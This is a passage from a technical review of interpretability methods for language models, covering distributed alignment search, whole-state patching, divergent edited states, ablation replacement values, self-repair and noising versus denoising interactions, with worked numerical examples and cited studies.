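| Place | Whole-state patching | DAS | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
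| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| second "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| final state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Whole-state patching suggests that the adjective in layer 8 matters more than the verb in layer 10, while a map of DAS effects would suggest the opposite. By layer 10, the model has apparently moved most of the information it needs from the verb to other positions.

The last column shows how DAS gets its extra effect at the verb. Freezing attention forces every later attention head to distribute its attention as it did in the unedited base run, so the edited state can still pass on its contents but can't attract more attention. Nearly all of the extra effect at the verb then disappears, because the learned direction had made later positions attend to a word they would otherwise have largely ignored. Freezing changes nothing for edits to the final state, because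 no attention heads come after it.

Over all 18,221 places, freezing attention removed 58 per cent of the summed excess of DAS's effect over that of whole-state patching, while whole-state patching kept 90 per cent of its effect. Attention is a large part of the dormant pathway in these models, but not all of it. In another example sentence, DAS moved the output by 0.49 T at a place where whole-state patching had no detectable effect, and freezing attention reduced this only to 0.43 T.

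Here too, the result depended on the target of the loss. A squared error aimed at T still produced inflated effects at most places, because a single position normally carries only part of the total. The effect ended close to that of whole-state patching at the same place when the loss used that as its target. A careless choice of direction can also inflate an effect without any training. The difference of means and the gradient of the output each had about nine-tenths of the summed effect of whole-state patching, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times that summed effect.

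### What happens to published results

CausalGym ranks methods for finding concepts by how strongly their swaps change the output, and DAS scored well above the others. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published scores by those of whole-state patching in the same benchmark. The median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. They also found that the released code had exchanged the base and source token positions, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, the scores for difference of means and probes rose almost to the level of whole-state patching on those 19 tasks. DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19, at each of the five model sizes they re-ran.

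When CausalGym's maps were rebuilt for six models, DAS's lead consisted almost entirely of effects beyond what whole-state patching produced at the same places. CausalGym itself reports a stricter score, which subtracts a method's success on a control task with arbitrary labels. On that score, DAS did no better than whole-state patching on the median task, except in the two smallest models. So the published ranking is a good guide to which method changes the output most, but weak evidence about which one best isolates a concept.

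Other results held up better. The route CausalGym described for words like "ever" matched the places where whole-state patching had its largest effects in a rebuilt map. An earlier study reported a sentiment direction that scored 109.8 per cent on a measure where the whole state must score exactly 100. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the test in seven models, the uncertainty interval included 100 per cent in six and lay below it in the seventh, so the apparent excess may have been noise.

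Scoring by IIA reduces the problem but does not remove it. At 8,800 of the 16,489 places with inflated effects, DAS also changed the answer significantly more often than whole-state patching did. When both methods change every answer, IIA can't detect an inflated effect. Whole-state patching is also bound to fail on many pairs in RAVEL and MIB, where only one of several attributes should change, so a higher score for DAS there need not mean that its effect is inflated.

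### The route test

To decide whether the model itself uses a place, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose the following test:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the place. Because information may matter only in combination with another part of the sentence, also measure how much the place adds when one other region of the same layer is patched too. Choose the better of these options on training pairs and measure it on test pairs.
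2. Measure the effect of the learned direction, with attention free and with attention frozen.
3. If the whole-state effect is clearly above zero, the place is on the model's route. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, and do not count any excess as further evidence about the place.
4. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, and the gap between them is significant, the place is "off-route". The learned effect is then no evidence that the model uses the place.

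DAS had off-route effects at 4,300 of the 18,221 places. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but a tenth exceeded 0.43 T. Allowing for a second region made little difference overall, since DAS still exceeded this stronger reference at 15,998 places.

The test provides good evidence about whether the difference between two sets of inputs reaches the output through a given place, but less about the direction. In the three-unit network, the disputed direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7 against 123.6 per cent), so the test would count part of its effect as inflated. To establish whether the model uses either direction, a researcher still needs to know what writes to it and what reads it.

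Whole-state patching also measures only the net effect. If a place contained two real pathways that cancelled out, the test would classify it as off-route, as if it had no effect. The test can also miss a route that needs three or more regions to change together, or one that runs through the earlier tokens of a phrase, since it patches only the last token. Like any whole-state swap, it can't identify which concept the model used if the pairs differ in more than one concept.

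### Must an explanation follow the model's usual route?

Tanyel and Ayvaz measure how much of an effect the model produces on the tested inputs, but they do not claim to settle whether the rest should be called an illusion. Makelov and colleagues want an explanation to describe what the model computes when it reads ordinary text, so they exclude pathways that only an edit can activate. Wu and colleagues also want to understand how the network computes, but they think its response to such an edit reveals part of its causal structure.

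The first position is more convincing for the claims most papers make. For example, "The model picks the name using a position signal in this MLP" is a claim about what happens when the model reads the sentence, and the result of copying the MLP's whole activation is strong evidence against it. The second position suits claims about what the model could do, or how someone could control it. Dormant pathways matter to a developer who wants to block a behaviour, because an edit that suppresses the behaviour through one may leave the usual pathway intact.

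Experiments could test part of the disagreement. Tanyel and Ayvaz ask whether inputs, as well as edits, can activate the pathways they found that the model does not normally use. If an unusual sentence made GPT-2 send the position signal through the disputed MLP, the pathway would belong in a full account of how the model handles text. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not search for such inputs, and neither side of the original dispute reports finding one.

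## What if the edited state is one the model never produces?

A dormant direction has the same value on all ordinary inputs, so any edit that changes it creates a state that no ordinary input produces. An edit can also create such a state without changing a dormant direction, by combining values that never occur together or by moving a value outside its normal range. The model still computes an output, but training fitted the weights only to states that text produces, so nothing ensured any particular response to other states.

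If the model never produces the edited state, positivity fails, as it did for the drug that no pregnant women took. Analysts of the drug could only extrapolate from other patients, but we can run a language model on the unfamiliar state. The result is hard to interpret because it isn't the model's prediction for any real sentence.

### Almost no edited state is exactly natural

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that the requirement to stay inside the natural support, taken literally, would rule out nearly every steering experiment. A model with a limited context window can read only finitely many prompts, so its natural states are a finite set of points in a continuous space, and a steered state would have to match one of them exactly. For a model with random initial weights and a smooth activation function, the probability of a match is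 zero, even if the steering vector is a difference of means computed from the model's own states. It remains zero after a finite amount of ordinary training. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the states would almost surely differ again at the next.

The theorem concerns exact equality, so it also applies to a state a millionth of a unit from a natural one, even though the model would respond to both almost identically. It therefore can't distinguish good edits from bad ones. To do that, researchers need to know how far a state has moved and whether the later layers respond to the difference. Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would reproduce steered states in three models. The closest states they found were still far from the steered ones, but they could try only a tiny share of possible prompts.

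### How a swap of natural values leaves the support

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, first posted in November 2025, Grant, Han and colleagues call an edited state divergent if it lies outside the natural support for the class or concept it is meant to express. Swapping parts of two natural states can produce a divergent state. Suppose the natural states lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2, or about 1.41, from the origin. The opposite combination gives (0, 0). Each coordinate value in these mixtures occurs in natural states, but neither mixture lies on the circle.

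Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between natural states always produces another natural state only if the natural states include every combination of the values their coordinates take. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. DAS rotates the states before swapping, so the box has to line up with the learned coordinates instead, and no rotation will help if the natural states fill a ball.

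The two-noun example has four natural states, one for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The state for "the boy with the keys" is (−0.4, 0.8), and the state for "the boys with the key" is (0.4, −0.8). Swapping along u, the direction that encodes the subject's number, copies the first coordinate of the second state into the first and gives (0.4, 0.8), which none of the four kinds of sentence produces. The output is 0.6, whereas the natural outputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Since 0.6 is positive, the model still chooses "open", and the swap counts as a success under IIA.

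Steering has a similar problem when the natural states lie along a curve, because adding more of a fixed vector moves a state in a straight line, off the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines states from which a model predicts a number, where the predictions follow a normal distribution. When researchers steered states with a predicted mean of 300 in a straight line towards those with a mean of 700, the predictions were too spread out when the mean reached 500. Moving along the curve of natural states kept the spread close to its usual value. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a surface fitted to natural states produced outputs closer to those of the unedited model than straight-line steering did.

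### Divergence in three common methods

Grant and colleagues measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into another. They compared edited states with natural ones, then subtracted the distance between natural states and the natural states that the edits were meant to imitate. They tested three methods:

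- **Mean-difference patching** added or subtracted the difference between two average states in Llama 3 8B, to change which items the model treated as belonging together. They used 100 contexts and four token positions, and averaged the distance over all layers.
- **Sparse autoencoder reconstruction** replaced 2,000 states from layer 25 of the same model with the autoencoder's approximations of them.
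- **DAS** swapped learned subspaces in a model with 7 billion parameters that judged whether a price lay within a given range. They compared 1,000 edited states with natural ones.

All three methods produced states that diverged from the natural ones by more than the baseline. This was true even of mean-difference patching, which controls the model's behaviour with high accuracy, so an edit can succeed without producing a natural state. The methods were tested on different models, layers and tasks, so these distances can't be used to rank them.

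An autoencoder's reconstruction differs from the original state even before a researcher edits any feature. If the researcher then edits one feature and compares the output with that of the original run, the difference reflects both the reconstruction error and the edit. Comparing the output with that of a run on the unedited reconstruction would remove most of the error's effect, although the edited feature may still interact with the error.

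### When divergence does no harm

An edited state's divergence from natural states doesn't undermine a claim about the model's output if it has no effect on later computation. Suppose the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding (1, 1) to the state doesn't change the result, because the two entries cancel in each row. Adding (1,000, 1,000) doesn't change it either, even though the state is then far from any natural one. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a state becomes less valid as steering moves it away from the natural states. That may be reasonable on average, but it can't hold for every direction.

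A divergent state can also be harmless if the later layers respond only to broad differences. For example, natural states might have the values (1, 1) or (3, 3), and the later layers' output might depend only on whether the second coordinate is positive. Copying that coordinate from the first state into the second gives (3, 1). The model never produces this state, but the second coordinate is still positive, so the output stays the same.

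Grant and colleagues stress that whether such an edit does harm depends on the claim it is used to support. In the matrix example, adding (1, 1) leaves the layer's output unchanged but alters the two products that cancel within each row. The edit does not affect a claim about the output, but it could undermine a claim about how the separate terms contribute. In their conference slides, they distinguish finding "a" computational pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway. An edit that switches the verb through an unusual circuit supports only the first claim.

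### When divergence misleads

Pernicious divergence, as Grant and colleagues use the term, activates pathways that are silent on natural inputs, or changes behaviour in contexts that nobody has tested. They illustrate the first problem with a small network that sorts states into two classes, A and B. The state h has four entries, and three hidden units compute ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rows of W and the entries of b are:

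| Unit | Row of W | Entry of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −0.5 |
| 3 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 |

The score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Each class has two natural states. The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the two B states should turn them into A:

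| State | Entries | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B₁ edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B₂ edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both edits flip the class. The edit to B₂ works through the first unit, which A₁ also activates, but the edit to B₁ works entirely through the third unit, which none of the four natural states activates. A researcher who looked only at the class would miss this difference and conclude that the vector captures what normally makes a state an A.

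Grant and colleagues say the patch crosses the decision boundary only through an unnatural circuit, but this is true only of B₁. The two edited states are equally far from their nearest natural states (√0.75, or about 0.87), so distance can't show which edit used the unnatural circuit. A record of the active units can, and Grant and colleagues suggest this kind of audit as one safeguard.

As another safeguard, they suggest moving an edited state to the nearest point in the region spanned by the natural states of the intended class. Both edited states then become (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of zero. They take the loss of the effect as confirmation that divergence caused it. But the network does not classify this point as A, even though it is the average of the two A states. A point between natural states may not be natural, so the test rejects the edit to B₂ along with the edit to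 B₁.

An edited state can also be misleading when each of its entries is within the normal range. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and the first two entries are always equal on natural inputs, so they cancel. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only the second entry from the source into the base produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives −1. The output now has the source's sign, which wrongly suggests that the second entry normally determines the sign. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models, but the example shows that checking each entry separately can miss a state the model never produces.

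### Changes that appear only in other contexts

An edit may behave well in every test and still change what the model does elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes. To illustrate them, they add a third class, C, and a value c supplied by the context. With u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the hidden units, the class scores are:

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + c − 1

The highest score wins, and A wins ties. The edited B₁ state has hidden units (0, 0, 0.5), so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network answers A as long as c is at most 0.75, so the edit looks successful in a test with c = 0. With c = 1, the same edit makes the network answer C, but no natural state produces C unless c is greater than 1.25.

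An edit to a language model's representation of the subject's number might produce the right verb in every test sentence but change the answer to a question later in the prompt. Nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any divergence that later layers might respond to, and repeat their edits in different contexts.

Researchers can also test the divergent part of an edit by itself. They find the natural states nearest to the edited one, fit a flat surface through them, and isolate the part of the edited state that lies off the surface. They then add this part to a wide range of other states to see whether it changes the output. This test is more informative than measuring the part's size, but it can still miss dormant changes that the chosen states don't reveal.

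### Which replacement value should an ablation use?

An ablation is meant to remove information, but it has to put some value in its place. Suppose a component's natural activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred at (3, 0):

| Replacement | Value | Distance to the nearest natural activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Mean | (3, 0) | 1 |
| Resampled | the activation from another input | 0 |
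| Optimised constant | whichever constant minimises the model's average loss | depends on the later layers |

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes zero ablation as out-of-distribution "by construction". The mean is usually closer to the states the model produces, but it can still be a value the model never produces, like the centre of the circle. In the network with classes A and B, the network does not even classify the average of the two A states as A.

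Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, about models that report how sure they are of an answer. They argue that the average of high-confidence and low-confidence states does not encode medium confidence, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not give "mediocre". They therefore use mean ablation to disrupt a position, and draw no conclusion from the specific confidence level the model then reports.

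A resampled state is one the model can produce, but the model may never produce it together with the states around it. If we replace the state at one position with a state from a sentence about "boys", the other positions still hold states from a sentence about "boy", and later attention heads may use both. Whole-state patching has the same limitation.

An optimised constant does no more damage than zero or the mean on the data used to choose it. This helps researchers measure how well the model can do without the information that varies from input to input. But the search minimises only the model's loss, so the constant may end up far from natural activations. In the circle example, if the loss kept falling as the first coordinate increased, the search would go far past the edge of the circle at (4, 0). A small loss might then mean that the component matters little, or that the constant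 has activated an unusual pathway that makes up for the component's absence.

### Training edits to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by changing how DAS learns its subspace. For each swap, they take natural states that already have the values the edited state should have, and average them to get a target, h_CL. In the agreement example, the target for a swap that makes "boy" plural while leaving "keys" alone would be the average state over real sentences with a plural subject and a plural nearby noun. The counterfactual latent loss penalises the difference between this target and the edited state ĥ:

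L_CL = ½|ĥ − h_CL|² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

They added this loss, multiplied by a weight ε, to the usual DAS loss and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter model that judges prices. With small values of ε, DAS found subspaces that gave a lower earth mover's distance and about the same IIA, which shows that some of the divergence was unnecessary. The method also required extra data. Prices vary continuously, so few states in the existing dataset had exactly the right values, and they had to generate a suitable input for each swap.

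In a second experiment they applied the loss only to the subspaces that encode the variables, and left out the usual DAS loss. They constructed artificial states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, and trained a small network to sort them into ten classes. The new loss reduced the earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was 99.7 per cent with the usual loss and 99.9 per cent with the new one, so accuracy alone barely reflected the difference.

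The difference in distance did matter on new classes. Networks were trained and subspaces learned on one group of four classes, and the subspaces were then tested on another group with different spacing. Subspaces learned with the new loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, greater distance during training went with lower IIA on the new classes. An increase of 0.1 in distance corresponded to a drop of about 3.4 percentage points, and distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in IIA.

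This supports reducing divergence, but the 30 runs mixed three training methods. Some other difference between the methods might affect how well their subspaces transfer, which would produce the same correlation. An experiment that varied divergence within one method would be a better test. The artificial classes also form compact clusters, so an average of natural states lies among them. On a curved set of states, the averaged target could be as unnatural as the average A state in the ReLU example.

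Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it. The loss penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence, and they have no general method for telling the two apart. They still expect a large enough set of test interventions to be adequate for many practical projects.

### Checking for divergence in practice

Some studies in 2026 check how far their edits move a state. Nadaf's paper presents a software library for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One of its tools, based on the work of Grant and colleagues, fits a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to a component's natural activations. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activation a:

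D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

This distance gives more weight to changes in directions in which natural activations vary little. The tool flags an activation when D exceeds 2. With a single dimension, that threshold would flag about 5 per cent of natural activations. But the activations in Nadaf's experiments have 4,096 dimensions, and the average squared distance of natural activations equals the number of dimensions. A typical natural activation therefore has D ≈ 64, so the tool would flag practically all of them. If D were divided by 64, nearly all natural activations would score very close to 1, and a threshold of 2 would miss large departures. A safer threshold would be based on the distances of natural activations that were not used to fit the distribution.

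The library classifies a flagged patch as harmless if it changes the reward by less than a tenth of the original difference between two answers, and as pernicious otherwise. This rule is based only on the size of the effect and ignores how the patch produced it. It would label both edits in the ReLU example pernicious, although one used a familiar unit, and it would label a dormant change harmless if it had no effect in the tested context. Nadaf reports no results from this tool.

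Kumaran and colleagues compared how much their edits changed the angle and length of a state with how much unedited states naturally vary. They asked Gemma 3 27B how confident it was in its answers to trivia questions, and found that the newline token after the answer held information that the model later used to report its confidence. The table shows how edits at that token in layer 25 changed the state. The last row compares pairs of unedited states from different questions.

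| Comparison | Cosine | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Steering, strength 5 | 0.992 to 0.994 | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Natural pairs, 5th to 95th percentile | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

All the edits kept lengths within the natural range, but the cosines for strong steering fell outside it. A cosine of 0.992 corresponds to an angle of about 7 degrees, roughly twice the angle at the natural 5th percentile. Kumaran and colleagues nevertheless concluded that all the edits stayed within the natural range.

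Mean ablation shows a more basic weakness of this check. It removes everything that distinguishes one question from another at that position, yet the cosine is still 0.999. The states there are nearly the same vector for every question, so the cosine mostly measures what they share. Subtracting the average state before comparing angles would make the check more sensitive to their differences.

The same edits at the next token served as a control. They moved the state about as far but had almost no effect on reported confidence. In the patching experiment, for example, restoring the original state at the newline recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4 per cent at the next token. This is good evidence that disturbing an arbitrary nearby state is not enough to change reported confidence, but it can't show that the edits at the newline used a natural pathway. If the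 model does not use the state at the next token to report confidence, no edit there would have an effect, natural or not.

Their swap experiment handles this problem better, because they copied the whole state at the newline from one question to another, so the model had produced every state they used. Some swaps paired questions with similar confidence, and others paired a high-confidence question with a low-confidence one. The copied state fits its new surroundings imperfectly in both kinds of swap, but in the high-low swaps, reported confidence moved towards that of the source question by more than it changed in the similar-confidence swaps. This comparison is much stronger evidence than any of the cosines against an unnatural state being the explanation.

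## Can the rest of the network hide or distort a component's effect?

Even an ablation that directly changes only one component can give a misleading measure of that component's importance. Suppose two components have values a and b, and the output y is 1 when either of them is 1. On a given input, both are 1. Setting only one of them to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting both to 0 changes y to 0. Anyone who tested the components one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

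Now suppose y is 1 only when both components are 1. Removing either one changes y from 1 to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole output, and the two effects add up to twice the total. The table shows how much y changes in these two cases and in a third, where the contributions add.

| Rule | Remove a | Remove both | Start with both at 0 and restore a |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = a OR b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
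| y = a AND b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y = a + b | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When two components, a and b, both affect a model's output, removing a tests whether it is necessary while b is present, and restoring a tests whether it is sufficient while b is absent. Both tests measure a's contribution to the output only if the effects of a and b are additive.

### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that a language model can compensate for much of the damage from ablating one of its layers. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top-scoring token. To measure the total effect, they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its outputs from other prompts, and recorded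 how far that score fell.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation may also disrupt later layers. After an ablation of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it by less. In the middle layers, the two changes together offset about 70 per cent of the drop in the token's score.

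Earlier researchers had seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused it. The Chinchilla model showed the effect despite being trained without dropout.

### How later components make up for a loss

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in single attention heads and on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

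Part of the repair comes from the model's final normalization, without any head or MLP responding. Before computing its final scores, the model divides the hidden state by a measure of the state's size. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the state, so this division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

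Another part of the self-repair comes from components that normally oppose the ablated one. Suppose one head adds 1 to a score, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Copy Suppression*, 2023) ablated the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small on the name task about Mary and John. Two opposing heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. Some other heads, which had shown no large opposing effect beforehand, began to support the right name after the ablation.

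Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general is the weakening of opposition that was already present. They tested four models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on the matching false one, or the reverse. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should respond suddenly, whereas opposition that was already present should weaken in proportion to the signal. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those opposed the signal.

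This is good evidence for constant opposition in these directions, but it doesn't show that constant opposition explains all self-repair. The researchers chose the directions because they promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 Small's name task, three of the ten heads they could test did not fit the pattern.

The experiment also shows why the amount of repair depends on the type of ablation. Suppose a neuron's value is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Setting it to 3 for both removes the difference. Setting it to 0 goes well past the false statement's value, so zero ablation pushes strongly towards "false", and the opposing components respond to that push.

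Self-repair also depends on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated name-copying heads in six Pythia models and compared ablations that removed the same direct contribution, 0.5 logits (the units of the model's scores). In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, so the preference for the right name ended slightly stronger than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it restored only about 0.12. The smaller model's opposing heads had been subtracting more from that preference, so it recovered more when ablation reduced their subtraction. The OPT models showed the same trend. These results all come from one task, and today's leading models may behave differently.

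### Overdetermined effects and broken chains

Mueller argued in 2024 that these are old problems for any theory that defines a cause by what would have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw and also without Billy's, so by this test neither throw was a cause. Philosophers call the breaking overdetermined, and it has the same structure as the OR rule.

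If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's breaks it first, Billy's throw is a preempted cause. Backup heads are like Billy's throw, and they are easier to find than overdetermining causes. Once researchers know the main heads, they can ablate them and see which others become important. With true overdetermination, ablating any one component leaves the output unchanged, so researchers don't know where to start. Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, where redundant components usually each make some measurable difference.

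An outcome can also depend on one event, and that event on an earlier one, without the outcome depending on the earlier event. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Something similar could happen when a language model continues "the boy with the keys". Suppose the plural "keys" pushes the model towards "open", but also activates a head that cancels this push. The choice of "opens" then depends on that head, and the head's activity depends on "keys" being plural, but the model would still choose "opens" if the word were "key".

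This matters for circuits, the sets of components and connections that researchers assemble to explain a behaviour. If researchers test each connection separately, they may find that A affects B and B affects the output, but this does not show that changing A would change the output. If they keep only components that change the output, they may leave out the ones that explain how B arises. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for "next in a sequence" with nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

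Keeping every local dependence would make the circuit too large to understand, so Mueller recommends keeping only some and testing on more varied data. Reasoning along the chain is safer when all of A's influence must pass through B and A can put B into any of its possible states. A whole residual stream may meet the first condition, but a single head or neuron rarely does.

### Patching in both directions

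Patching in both directions can reveal some of these interactions without a search through combinations. Noising is an ordinary interchange intervention on one component, with the original input as the base and an altered input as the source. Denoising exchanges the two roles. Write Y₁₁ for the output on the original input and Y₀₀ for the output on the altered one. In Y₁₀ only the component has its original value, and in Y₀₁ only the component has its altered value. Then

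noising effect = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁

denoising effect = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

If the altered input sets both a and b to 0, the interaction is −1 for the OR rule, 1 for the AND rule and 0 for the sum. A negative interaction is therefore a sign that something else can produce the component's effect, and a positive one is a sign that the component's effect depends on something else.

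Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found both positive and negative interactions in GPT-2 Small's name task. Backup heads had small noising effects because of negative interactions. Heads that detect a repeated name had denoising effects near zero, since restoring them does little unless other heads are also working. Ranking heads by either test alone would miss some of the circuit.

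The two tests often rank heads differently, but they agree more when the inputs are similar. In GPT-2 Small, the rankings were almost identical for subject-verb agreement (correlation 0.996), where the altered sentence differs in a single word. On a task that requires choosing a later year, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the output responds linearly, and that its maximum possible size shrinks as the two inputs' activations become more similar. This may explain why direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect in Vig and colleagues' study, where the inputs also differed by one word.

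*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses noising and denoising to classify the connections in a circuit. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. A circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate to reproduce the model's output. Searches for small circuits therefore tend to drop the others, and which ones they drop can vary from run to run.

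Chen and colleagues checked the AND, OR and ADDER labels in GPT-2 Small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, as expected if the heads act as backups.

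However, the labels depend partly on the method. Researchers must choose how many connections each search may keep, and if one search keeps many more than the other, some ADDER connections get the wrong label. The proportions of the three gates also changed considerably with the search algorithm. The new circuits were more complete than the old ones but reproduced the model's output about as well.

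### Removing components together

Patching one component in both directions shows that it interacts with the rest of the network, but not which other components are involved. Joint ablation can identify them. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again after removing a known set of main heads, then look for heads whose effect grows. Under the OR rule, b has no effect while a is present and an effect of 1 once a is gone. A component that does nothing has no effect either time. Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed for each component from the intact model alone can always distinguish a component like b from one that does nothing.

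In GPT-2 Small, ablating the three main name-copying heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. Ranking the other heads after removing the main three placed a backup above a non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score based on the intact model. The figure fell to about 40 per cent when the three heads removed were other sets that did similar damage, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced. The method can't find an overdetermined effect from scratch, because someone must first supply the main heads.

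Ablating more components doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small with their outputs on altered prompts reduced the model's preference for the right name less than replacing only those of the 26 heads in the published circuit.

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether one head's measured effect stays the same after another head changes. Patching one head at a time gives little evidence about this, because the later head recomputes when we patch the earlier one, while the earlier head keeps its original value when we patch the later one. We also need runs that change the earlier head and set the later one to a chosen value. They did this for two connected heads in GPT-2 Small's name task and found that changing the earlier head altered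 the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6 per cent. They call the result exploratory, but it shows that two connected heads can have nearly independent effects.

A further 185 runs on GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B compared how well different designs could detect an interaction between two attention layers. In 171 of them, joint patching would have made the interaction more than ten times as visible (in mean square) as patching one place at a time.

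### Freezing the components that respond

Researchers can test how much later components' responses to an ablation matter by freezing chosen ones, which means holding them at their original outputs. Gupta and colleagues did this after ablating the name-copying heads. The table shows how much the model's preference for the right name fell, in logits.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall with nothing frozen | Fall with backup heads frozen | Fall with backup and opposing heads frozen |
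|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
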